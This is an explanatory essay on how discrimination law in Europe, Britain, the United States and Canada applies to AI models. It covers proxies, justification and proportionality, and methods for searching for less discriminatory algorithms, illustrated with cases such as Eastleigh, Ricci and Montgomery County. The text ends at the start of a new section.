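Eastleigh, a town in southern England, let people of state pension age swim free at its pool. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were the same age, over 60 but under 65, so she swam free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal sided with the council, reasoning that it had applied the same condition to both of them and had not acted because of his sex.

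The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in 1990. As XpertHR's *James v Eastleigh Borough Council [1990] IRLR 288 HL* explains, the test was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. A woman of his age would have swum for free, so the council had discriminated directly, and its wish to help pensioners was no defence.

The Greek height requirement excluded some men as well as women, but the pension age rule at Eastleigh disadvantaged only men, even though it sounds just as neutral. Everyone under 60 paid to swim and everyone over 65 swam free, but between 60 and 64 men paid and women didn't. British judges call this "exact correspondence". Everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it.

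### When a model's rule stops being neutral

Most legal scholars have treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), argue that this narrow focus is legally flawed and that some widely used algorithms may discriminate directly. The clearest cases involve a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The EU's court has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples cannot marry. A credit-scoring model that favoured married applicants in such a country would therefore discriminate directly.

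The EU's court does not require a rule's criterion to correspond exactly to a protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that banning all visible political, philosophical and religious signs at work was not direct discrimination, because anyone may hold a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Under the British test, which requires exact correspondence, that ban would not be direct discrimination, because it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

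Weerts and colleagues conclude from these cases that a person must meet the criterion, or fail to meet it, because of the protected characteristic, and that a correlation is not enough. They divide the question into "proxy capacity", whether the inputs contain a criterion inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and "proxy use", whether the model relies on that criterion to someone's disadvantage.

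They illustrate capacity with 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, a dataset researchers often use to test models. One column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household.

| | Husband | Wife | Any other relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19,715 | 3 | 12,932 |
| Women | 1 | 2,328 | 13,863 |

"Husband" and "wife" identify a person's sex by definition, and almost perfectly in the data. The overall association between the column and sex is only 0.271, on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable, because more than half the people are in other categories. An auditor who checked only the overall figure could miss the proxy. In the same data, all 23 people from Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would be unlikely to accept that link because the sample is tiny and, in *Jyske Finans*, the EU's court refused to presume ethnic origin from country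 of birth.

Some inputs may be a proxy for a protected characteristic only in combination. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year, a person's attendance there or age alone doesn't reveal their sex, but the two together may. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the inputs. This model should be the same type as the deployed one so that it can find the same kinds of pattern.

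To test whether a system uses a criterion, an auditor can change "husband" to "wife" in one record, leave everything else the same and see whether the score crosses the cut-off. The criterion must have significantly influenced the worse result, but it need not be the only cause. A criterion that is only a background fact does not count. For example, if a women-only gym sacks an employee for stealing from its changing room, the reason is the theft, even though a man would never have had access to the room.

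The objective affects how likely a model is to use such a proxy. An advertising system that maximises clicks and knows users' locations to the nearest metre could respond to visits to women's toilets or a mosque, even if nobody asked it to consider sex or religion. A prediction target can cause the same problem. If a model predicts who will be at work every day next year and gives lower scores to people who show signs of pregnancy, a European court could well call that direct sex discrimination. The health software that predicted cost is different, because many white patients also have low medical bills.

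A model that passes these tests may still discriminate directly. Weerts and colleagues offer the tests as a way to find warning signs, partly because the courts have been inconsistent. The tests are unnecessary if the model receives the protected characteristic itself. For example, a claimant who proved that Facebook's software used gender, and that this significantly influenced who saw a job ad, would not need to show that the software used a proxy for gender.

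Campbell and Smith (2022) instead say, in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, that direct discrimination occurs when someone regards another person's protected characteristic as a reason for treating them badly. Eastleigh's council did not regard being male as a reason to charge for swimming, so the case looks indirect on this account. A developer who never thought about sex would also rarely discriminate directly, whatever the model had learned.

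### Why it is hard to say what a proxy is

Disagreement about the border between direct and indirect discrimination is partly about what "proxy" means. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) groups existing definitions into three kinds and tests them on examples. In one, a life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In another, a bank's model uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan and, as a result, turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

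| Definition | A trait is a proxy if... | Support group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | it predicts the target only because it correlates with the protected characteristic | Yes | No, as it also reflects income and wealth |
| Historical | past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional | someone chose it in order to select by the protected characteristic | No | No |

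The intentional definition comes from American constitutional law. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. Machine learning would almost never produce a proxy under this definition, because nobody trains the model to find one.

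Hellman thinks people use the word in all three senses, so examples alone cannot show which definition is right. She argues that the useful question is whether the law should treat a trait as if it were the protected characteristic. The answer depends on two older disputes, one over whether discrimination is about a person's reasons or about what caused the treatment, and the other over why the law protects some characteristics and not others.

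She argues that causes matter, and that the law protects characteristics such as race because treating people differently by race is especially likely to demean them. She therefore counts attendance at Wellesley, a well-known women's college, as a proxy for sex when a hiring model marks its graduates down. She finds postcodes a harder case, and bases her decision on the public memory of banks refusing to lend in Black neighbourhoods. A developer cannot make these judgements by calculation from the training data.

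### When the correction itself is challenged

Intent is much easier to prove when a developer changes an objective to reduce a disparity, because the developer's records may state the reason. The leading American case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, and the ten highest scorers were all white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

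The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer could do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were unequal enough to make a prima facie case, but the Court thought the exams were job-related and saw no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative.

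One proposed alternative was to change the weights of the written and oral exams from 60% and 40% to 30% and 70%, which would have put some Black candidates in line for promotion. The Court found no evidence that the new weights were equally valid, and added that changing them after the exam might have violated a separate ban on altering test scores based on race. But it also said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. A developer is therefore much safer comparing objectives before anyone has been scored.

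The US Justice Department has since taken a stricter view of intention. In guidance of 29 July 2025 to organisations that receive federal money, which Hellman quotes, the department warns that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting can be unlawful proxies if organisations adopt them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". This is the department's reading of the law, and Hellman says that existing law is unclear on whether intention alone makes a criterion a proxy. She considers a college that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. She thinks this preference is not a proxy for race in the sense that matters, because it is much less likely than a racial preference to demean anyone.

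### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The school district changed its admissions criteria in 2017 after consultants criticised racial and economic disparities. At one school, Asian American pupils made up 45.6% of those invited in the three years before the change and 31.5% in the three years after.

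When the pandemic made an in-person test impractical, the district replaced that system with a lottery. To enter, pupils must score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for a group of parents, calculates that in maths, pupils at the richest schools, where Asian Americans are concentrated, had to reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district, while pupils at the poorest had to reach the 60th. The parents say the district intended to reduce the number of Asian American pupils.

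The Court has been asked whether parents who allege a discriminatory purpose must show that neutral criteria had a disparate impact on the targeted group before a court may consider evidence of intent. The claim arises under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies. The validity of Title VII's disparate-impact rule is not before the Court.

Whether a new rule has harmed a group can depend on the baseline. Suppose a group makes up 25% of applicants, and a new rule cuts its share of places from 45% to 35%. Its share is now 10 percentage points lower than under the old rule, but still 10 points higher than its share of applicants. The lower courts used the applicant pool as the baseline and dismissed the case, because Asian Americans' share of admissions exceeded their share of applicants. The parents reply that this baseline would let a district set racial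 targets, meet them through a neutral criterion and never have to explain its motives. They cite two federal appeals courts that looked at the effect on individuals instead.

Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) responds that the lottery does not use race and that Asian Americans' share of places rose at two of the four schools in the lottery's first year. The Board also argues that the parents should lose whichever baseline applies, because the trial judge found no plausible evidence of discriminatory intent. A ruling is due by the end of June 2027, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*. If the parents win, a public agency that chose an AI objective to change the racial mix of its results could face a trial even if the group that lost places remained over-represented.

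### Racial balancing or a better rule?

Critics argue that liability for disparate effects encourages organisations to adjust their rules until they get acceptable racial figures. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions because of racial outcomes. In an *Amicus Brief* supporting the Montgomery County parents, Morenoff, Shapiro and Burrus (2026) object that the district crafted neutral policies "with an eye toward racial outcomes". A company with no interest in racial balance might still aim for it as the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit.

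Defenders reply that replacing a bad rule with a better one for everybody does not treat anyone differently by race. In *Ricci*, Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the white firefighters had no vested right to promotion under a flawed exam. Similarly, a patient who qualified for extra care only because the software used spending to measure illness has no obvious claim to keep that care. This reply is strong when the new rule is better for reasons unrelated to race, but much weaker when the developer can explain the change only by pointing to the new racial figures.

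European lawyers have a similar argument about "positive action", meaning measures that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group. The EU's court assesses such measures strictly, so developers who correct their models would face a heavy burden if their corrections were labelled positive action. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts et al., 2024) argues that this label often rests on a mistaken assumption that the uncorrected system was neutral. Bias can enter through the data, the model or the policy that turns predictions into decisions. In the health software, both the data and the single cut-off worked against Black patients. The Dutch equality body reasoned in much the same way about the dating app Breeze.

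### Which design changes carry the most risk?

Judging by these cases, the legal risk rises as a correction depends more openly on group membership.

| Design change | Do people with identical data still get identical results? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | Yes | Lowest, if the new target better measures the aim |
| Drop a variable | Yes | Low, if there is a reason besides the group figures |
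| Constrain training | Yes, if the finished model does not receive the characteristic | Moderate |
| Set group-specific cut-offs | No | Highest |

Changing a target from cost to illness is easy to defend because the health programme's purpose is to address illness. The developer should record why the new target serves that purpose better, since a note saying only that it raised one group's share of the patients selected would help a plaintiff.

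Dropping a variable also keeps the same rule for everyone. In Europe, a developer may have to drop a variable that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as "husband" is to sex. In the United States, if the developer removes a useful predictor solely to help one group, a plaintiff could make the same argument about intention as the Montgomery County parents.

Constraining training means adding the disparity to the objective:

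total penalty = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error of 10 and a gap of 8, and another has an error of 11 and a gap of 3. With λ at 0.1, their penalties are 10.8 and 11.3, so training favours the first. With λ at 0.5, they are 14 and 12.5, so it favours the second. The finished model can apply the same formula to everyone, but the developer designed the objective to change group results. American policy on such objectives has shifted, and the racial targets in the Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta are hard to reconcile with the department's 2025 guidance.

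Group-specific cut-offs are the hardest to defend, because two people with the same score can get different results because of their group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them outright in employment tests when the groups are defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Europe they are direct discrimination unless they meet the strict conditions for positive action or the developer can persuade a court that they only correct an error. In the health example, a cut-off $1,801 lower for Black patients would offset the average error in the scores, but the hospital would have to sort patients by race to apply it. Predicting illness instead removes part of that error without sorting patients by race.

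## What does the law accept as a justification?

An organisation may keep a rule or model that disadvantages a protected group if it has a good enough reason. Courts in Europe judge the reason by proportionality. They ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the rule helps achieve it, whether a less harmful rule would do and, in some courts, whether the benefit outweighs the harm. American and Canadian courts use different tests and place the burden of proof differently. For AI, the main dispute is whether a company can defend a model simply by showing that it predicts its target well.

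### A real need: *Bilka-Kaufhaus*

Bilka, a German department store chain, gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. Most of its part-timers were women. Bilka said it wanted to encourage full-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoon and Saturday shifts. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the EU's court told the German judges that the rule was lawful if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

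The Court left the answer to the German judges, but Bilka might struggle to justify its pension rule. Although a shop needs staff on Saturdays, the rule also penalised part-timers who were happy to work then, and Bilka could perhaps have filled the shifts by paying more for them.

Tobler finds that the EU's court accepts most aims fairly easily, provided the need is genuine, and that defendants have more trouble defending the means. A rule is suitable only if it pursues the aim consistently and systematically. An employer that screens applicants for predicted punctuality but never checks when its existing staff arrive would have difficulty meeting this condition. A rule is necessary only if no other rule with a smaller disparate effect would achieve the aim. The Greek police height requirement looked weak on both suitability and necessity.

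Saving money alone does not justify a rule with discriminatory effects. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) cites guidance from Britain's equality regulator that an aim is not legitimate if the organisation simply finds it cheaper to discriminate. A developer who chose a target only because the data were free would therefore need a better reason. Cost does matter when a court compares alternatives. *Discriminatory AI and the Law* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2022) explains that an alternative may fail the necessity test if it takes much more of the decision-maker's time or money, or moves the burden to other people. A European tax authority could therefore point out that the proposed replacement for its postal audits costs ten times as much, although it could not defend the audits merely by saying that they are cheap.

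### Weighing benefit against harm: *Homer*

Mr Homer became a legal adviser to a British police database in 1995, when applicants with exceptional experience did not need a law degree. The employer later had trouble attracting staff, and in 2005 it introduced a pay structure with three thresholds, the highest of which required a degree. He was 62 when the employer graded him under the new structure. A part-time degree would have taken him four years, and he was due to retire at 65.

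In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that the degree rule put people of Homer's age at a disadvantage and sent the question of justification back to the Employment Tribunal. The court said that an employer's business need can be a legitimate aim, but the rule must be an appropriate and "(reasonably) necessary" way to achieve it. Lady Hale gave the example of a pay scale that rises with age, which is not an appropriate way to reward experience if it ignores how much experience people have. The tribunal also had to compare the rule's effect on the group with the importance of the aim to the employer. According to Brightmine, a British employment law service, the tribunal then decided that the employer's actions were not justified.

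The judges added that an exception for Mr Homer alone would have been the wrong response to a discrimination claim, because the employer has to justify the rule itself. Any change would have to help everyone the rule had disadvantaged, without discriminating against others. Similarly, a company does not justify its model by overriding the score of the one applicant who complains.

"Reasonably necessary" is a weaker standard than "necessary". Lane and Ingleby (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination, Justification and Proportionality*, trace how British judges arrived at it. A 1982 judgment accepted any reason that was "acceptable to right-thinking people as sound and tolerable". After *Bilka*, the Court of Appeal tightened the test, but instead of requiring strict necessity, it balanced the discriminatory effect against the employer's reasonable needs. Employers failed to justify their rules in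 21 of the 44 Employment Appeal Tribunal decisions that Lane and Ingleby reviewed from 1992 to 2015. Still, they argue that tribunals examine the employer's needs far more closely than the harm to the group.

British courts set out the full test for justification most clearly in human rights cases. *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (Public Law for Everyone, 2025) lists the four questions: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

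Tobler describes a separate weighing of benefit and harm as rare in the EU court's discrimination cases. Von Ungern-Sternberg says that the court normally considers only suitability and necessity, though it increasingly adds this weighing as a third step. *Case for replicable structured full proportionality analysis in all cases* argues that EU courts always do the weighing, even when they don't present it as a separate stage.

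The last step, weighing benefit against harm, can decide a case. Suppose a fraud model catches 101 frauds a year and the best alternative catches 100, but the model also sends 500 more innocent people from one ethnic minority for investigation. If the aim is to catch as much fraud as possible, no alternative is as good, so the model is arguably necessary. A judge could still decide that catching one more fraud does not justify investigating 500 more innocent people.

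### Business necessity and accommodation

Under Title VII, an employer that shows business necessity does not also have to prove that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

Canada's legal test comes from a case about a forest firefighter, Tawney Meiorin. She had done the job satisfactorily for three years when the government of British Columbia introduced fitness tests, including a 2.5-kilometre run in 11 minutes. She missed the time limit by about 49 seconds and lost her job. Most men passed on their first attempt, but only about a third of women did.

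In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada held that an employer must show three things: that it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job, that it honestly believed the standard was necessary for that purpose, and that the standard is reasonably necessary. To meet the third requirement, the employer must prove that it could not accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. Hardship depends on factors such as cost and the size of the employer's operation. The government had no convincing evidence that a firefighter needed to run that fast to work safely, so Ms Meiorin won.

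The same court soon applied the test outside employment. British Columbia had cancelled Terry Grismer's driving licence because he had lost part of his side vision, and it allowed no exceptions for people with his condition. The court accepted road safety as an aim but held that the province should have let him show that he could drive safely. In Canada, then, a standard can be unlawful because it provides no way to assess individuals, whereas in *Homer* an exception for one person would not have answered the claim. A developer could take Grismer's case as a reason to offer individual assessments to people whose circumstances make a score unreliable.

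| System | What the defendant must prove | What the claimant must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The aim is legitimate, the rule is suitable, and no less harmful rule would do | Nothing |
| Britain | The aim is legitimate, and the rule is suitable, reasonably necessary and worth its effect on the group | Nothing |
| United States (Title VII) | The rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity | An equally effective alternative has a smaller disparate effect, and the employer refuses to adopt it |
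| Canada | The purpose is connected to the job, the employer acted in good faith, and accommodation would cause undue hardship | Nothing |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has looked for an alternative. In Europe or Canada, a company that never compared its model with another may be unable to prove that it needed that model. In the United States, the claimant has to find the alternative, usually without the training data or the means to build a competing model.

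### The same questions about an objective

A developer can apply the proportionality test to an objective by turning each step into a question. Courts have not applied this test to the American health software that predicted patients' costs, but the software is a useful example because the researchers measured what effects other prediction targets would have had.

**Is the aim stated apart from the metric?** The programme's aim was to find patients who needed extra care, and its software predicted next year's costs. If the developer treats predicting costs as the aim, the target will always look suitable, because it is being compared with itself. Similarly, a job advertising system might aim to tell people about work they could do and would want, which is different from getting clicks.

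**Does the target measure the aim?** Cost has some connection with illness, so it would probably pass a lenient suitability test, but it understated the needs of Black patients. The developer should therefore produce evidence about the target as well as the model. Von Ungern-Sternberg similarly distinguishes a prediction from the decision that follows from it, both of which have to be proportionate. An accurate prediction that somebody will miss appointments could justify sending a reminder but not refusing treatment.

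**Would another target or weighting serve the aim?** The researchers' model that predicted chronic illness selected more Black patients and found more of the illness, so it would be very hard to argue that predicting cost is necessary for finding sick patients. Developers have technical methods for finding such models, but an alternative need not be a model. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests collecting the missing information directly, as when a blood service tests every donation for HIV instead of excluding groups of donors. Another option is random selection, which in tax audits spreads the burden equally and prevents people from learning how to avoid being flagged by the model.

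**Is the gain worth the burden on those harmed?** Von Ungern-Sternberg separates the harm of the decision itself, such as a refused loan, from the harm of a mistaken prediction and the harm of associating a whole group with something bad. An accuracy figure gives some information about mistakes but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A wrongly rejected job applicant loses a chance of an interview, while a patient wrongly left out of a care programme might end up in hospital. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients, but a hospital that used this to justify the model would have to explain why finding expensive patients mattered more than finding sick ones.

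### Does accuracy justify a model?

Some legal scholars expect most models to pass the European test. In *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, Hacker (2018) warned that the statistical basis of machine learning generally offers companies "a fast-track to justification". In *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?*, Martínez-Ramil (2022) analysed decisions of the EU's court and agreed that discriminatory outputs would be justifiable in most scenarios.

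Under the case law, a company may be able to justify a model with discriminatory effects by showing that it is accurate. *Bilka* requires a real business need. Hiring productive staff and lending to people who will repay are such needs, and the Court seldom rejects an aim. A model that predicts productivity or repayment better than the company's old method helps to meet the need. If the developer has already picked the most accurate model, the company can argue that no alternative works as well. The Court may then accept the justification without weighing the harm that remains.

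The Court has also accepted broad generalisations on little evidence. In *Cadman* (2006), a woman at Britain's Health and Safety Executive earned less than men in the same grade who had served longer. The Court held that length of service generally brings experience, which generally improves performance, so an employer did not have to prove this for a particular job unless the worker raised serious doubts. A company with test results for its model would have better evidence than this generalisation.

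The weakness in this argument is that accuracy only measures how well a model predicts its target. In an invented example, a company has 100 employees from each of two groups, A and B, and 60 in each group do their jobs well. Managers give good ratings to all 60 in group A, but to only 45 of the 60 in group B, and to nobody else. The company trains a model that predicts every rating correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
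|---|---|---|
| Employees who do the job well | 60 | 60 |
| Employees with good ratings | 60 | 45 |
| Employees the model selects | 60 | 45 |
| Errors in predicting ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Good workers the model misses | 0 | 15 |

The model is 100% accurate against its training labels but misses a quarter of group B's good workers. Many fairness metrics would also miss the problem. Wachter and colleagues call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly will always satisfy it. They classify 13 of 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving. Equal error rates are an example, and the model satisfies this metric because its error rate is zero for both groups. Comparing selection rates would reveal a difference, 60% against 45%, but not whether the managers or the workers were responsible for it.

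Wachter and colleagues say that a company that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions has chosen to keep the inequality in its data and must defend that choice. They argue that the choice will usually fail the necessity test because less harmful metrics exist. They also say claimants could make a prima facie case just by showing significant past inequality in a field such as employment. This goes further than the cases, in which claimants had to connect the disadvantage to the disputed rule. A history of unequal hiring does not prove that a particular company's target reproduces that inequality.

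By contrast, accuracy is a strong defence when the target is close to the aim. Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts who will repay, and one group repays less often because its members earn less. The bank wants its money back, and borrowers are worse off with loans they can't afford. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that blindly enforcing equal lending rates could drive more people in disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy. A court could still ask whether smaller loans or better information about applicants' finances would reduce the gap between groups.

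In later lecture slides, Hacker (2022) draws much the same line. He treats a disparity as justifiable if it reflects a real difference between groups and the data approximate reality, but not if it comes from biased modelling. He puts the health software's choice of target in the second category, so he would not let every accurate model use the fast track he had warned of.

Hinsch argues in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for each demographic group, which goes further towards accepting accuracy as a justification. But Hinsch treats the distribution of burdens as a separate matter of justice and requires individual burdens to be proportionate, so a company with an accurate model would still have to answer the last question in the full proportionality test.

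In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its aptitude tests with a study comparing employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The US Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. A good match between a prediction and a label is weak evidence of job-relatedness if the label may not measure job performance.

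The sceptics are therefore right about models whose target is nearly the same as a legitimate aim, but they overstate the value of accuracy for other models. The defendant bears the burden of proof, so a company that predicts ratings should have to show that ratings measure performance. A judge impressed by an accuracy figure may not ask for that evidence. *Cadman* makes this more likely because it lets employers rely on a plausible generalisation until the claimant casts serious doubt on it, and the claimant may lack the data to do so.

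### Is the test too vague for engineers?

An engineer could reasonably object that proportionality has no numerical threshold and that even judges disagree about it. Lane and Ingleby describe a British case about a Jewish school that refused to admit a boy because he was not of Jewish descent through his mother. The Supreme Court decided the case as direct discrimination, but most of the judges also considered whether the policy could be justified. Five thought it could not, and two thought it could because they gave more weight to the school's needs. Tribunals also get the test wrong. In 11 of the 21 appeals that claimants won in Lane and Ingleby's sample, the appeal judges overturned the tribunal's decision on justification.

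A 2025 sanctions case shows the same problem outside discrimination law. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, most of the judges accepted severe restrictions on a businessman, Mr Shvidler, because the government's aims were vitally important. Lord Leggatt applied the same test to the same evidence and dissented, dismissing the government's account of how the restrictions served those aims as "armchair theories".

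Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that the test's flexibility is useful because courts can adapt it to different kinds of prediction and different harms. The test also fixes the order of the questions and who has to answer them, which can settle much of a case. Suppose a developer has three hiring models for the same job, and the target they predict is a sound measure of performance.

| Model | Correct predictions | Selection-rate ratio |
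|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.70 |
| B | 80% | 0.85 |
| C | 78% | 0.95 |

Model A fails the necessity test because B is just as accurate and has a smaller disparate effect, so the developer can reject A without a theory of justice. Choosing between B and C is harder, because C is two percentage points less accurate but gives a more equal result. Under a strict reading of necessity, the developer may keep B because C does not serve the aim equally well. A British tribunal could ask whether B's extra accuracy is reasonably necessary and important enough to justify its effect on the group. The answer would depend on how much harm the errors do, and two percentage points may matter far more in choosing airline pilots than in choosing shop assistants.

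Engineers can measure error rates and estimate what better data would cost, but for von Ungern-Sternberg, how accurate a system must be and whether a difference in errors between groups is tolerable are legal questions. A developer who must choose between B and C before any court has ruled cannot be certain that the choice is lawful. They can still record the aim, the alternatives they tested and why they accepted the remaining disparity, which is the evidence a European court would expect from the defendant.

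## How can a developer find a less discriminatory objective?

A developer looking for a less discriminatory alternative can keep the target variable and search for another model that predicts it equally well, or can change the target. Most published methods keep the target, because two models that predict the same thing are easy to compare. Changing the target can remove errors that would remain in any model that predicts the original target, but the developer then needs a new way to judge whether the alternative is equally effective.

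### Many models fit one task

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that there are almost always several models that perform equally well on the same task but differ in whom they get wrong, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. This contradicts the assumption, which people often make, that a prediction problem has one best solution and that reducing a disparity must therefore lower accuracy. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay.

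| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, group A | 0 | 5 |
| Good borrowers refused, group B | 10 | 5 |
| Bad borrowers approved, group A | 10 | 5 |
| Bad borrowers approved, group B | 0 | 5 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 60% and 40% | 50% and 50% |

Both models refuse ten people who would repay and approve ten who would not, so if the loans are the same size the lender earns the same from either. But the selection-rate ratio is 0.67 for the first model and 1 for the second. A lender that had trained only the first might wrongly conclude that accurate lending requires a gap in selection rates.

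Models differ partly because training involves chance, such as which records go into the training data and in what order. Developers also make many choices that narrow the range of models they see. If they choose a model on performance alone, they will find one with a small disparity only by luck, so Black, Koepke and colleagues propose a legal duty to search for one.

### Retraining and choosing

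The simplest search is to train the same kind of model many times and keep the one with the smallest gap. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested this on German credit data and on US census data, which they used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. They trained 100 models by varying the random seed or resampling the training data, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured its gap on another.

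On the census data, the chosen model's gap in selection rates was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the 100 models, depending on the type of model. The choice also slightly improved performance for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but worsened it for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. On the German data, which had only 1,000 records and almost no gap, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

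The chosen model often wasn't the best of the 100 on new data. With random forests on the census data, it was best between 30% and 37% of the time, and on the German data about 1% of the time, which is no better than picking at random. A developer who searches in good faith will therefore reject some models that later prove less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for that.

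A firm also needs to know when it may stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it ÷ value of reducing the gap by one unit

If training a model costs $50 and the firm values each percentage point cut from the gap at $5,000, it can stop once the next model is expected to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The firm can't know this expected reduction, but the method calculates an upper limit that the reduction is very unlikely to exceed. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th narrowed the gap by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

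A firm could show such a calculation to a court, but the firm decides how much a smaller gap is worth. If it sets that value near zero, it can stop searching immediately. The guarantee also covers only the training procedure the firm repeated. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends searching across different types of model as well as within one type.

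### Searching by optimisation

Retraining samples models at random. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, instead use software to look for the least discriminatory model directly. They state the problem as follows:

minimise gap(*f*)

subject to FNR(*f*) ≤ FNR(*f*₀) + *ε*₁ and FPR(*f*) ≤ FPR(*f*₀) + *ε*₂

Here *f*₀ is the lender's current model and *f* a possible replacement. Among people who would repay, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share the model refuses. Among people who would default, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share it approves. The two *ε* terms set how much the lender will let each rate rise, and may be zero. The gap can be any measured difference between groups. In the paper's experiments it is the difference in FNR, so in the invented example Model 2 reduces it from 20 percentage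 points to zero and meets both constraints exactly.

Limiting the rates of both wrongful refusals and defaults protects the lender better than requiring equal accuracy. By one rule of thumb, a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, so a model that replaced wrongful refusals with the same number of defaults would be equally accurate but less profitable.

The software searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone above a cut-off. It returns the best model found so far and a lower bound on the gap that any linear model can achieve. Suppose the lender's current model has a gap of 10 points, the best model found has a gap of 4, and the lower bound is 3. The lender then knows that a better model exists and that further searching could reduce the gap by at most one more point. If the lower bound were 9.8, the lender would have evidence that the current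 gap was nearly unavoidable. Gillis and colleagues call the first result discovery and the second refutation. A refutation holds only for linear models with the same data, inputs and target.

They ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three public datasets, two types of lender's model and three sets of lending conditions. On the records it searched, the software found a smaller gap every time, and in 14 audits it proved that no linear model could do better. On separate test records, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18. The figures below are for logistic regression under normal conditions. The groups are men and women, except in the FICO data, where they are people with long and short credit histories.

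| Dataset | Gap in the records searched | Gap in test records | Bad risks approved in test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity credit | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Census income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

These results are less impressive once both constraints are taken into account. On test records, the alternative kept both error rates at or below those of the lender's model in only two of the 18 audits, both using census data. On the German data it approved almost twice as many bad risks, so no bank would consider it equally effective. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders who find an alternative to treat it as a reason to rebuild their model, not as a ready replacement.

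### Why past data can mislead

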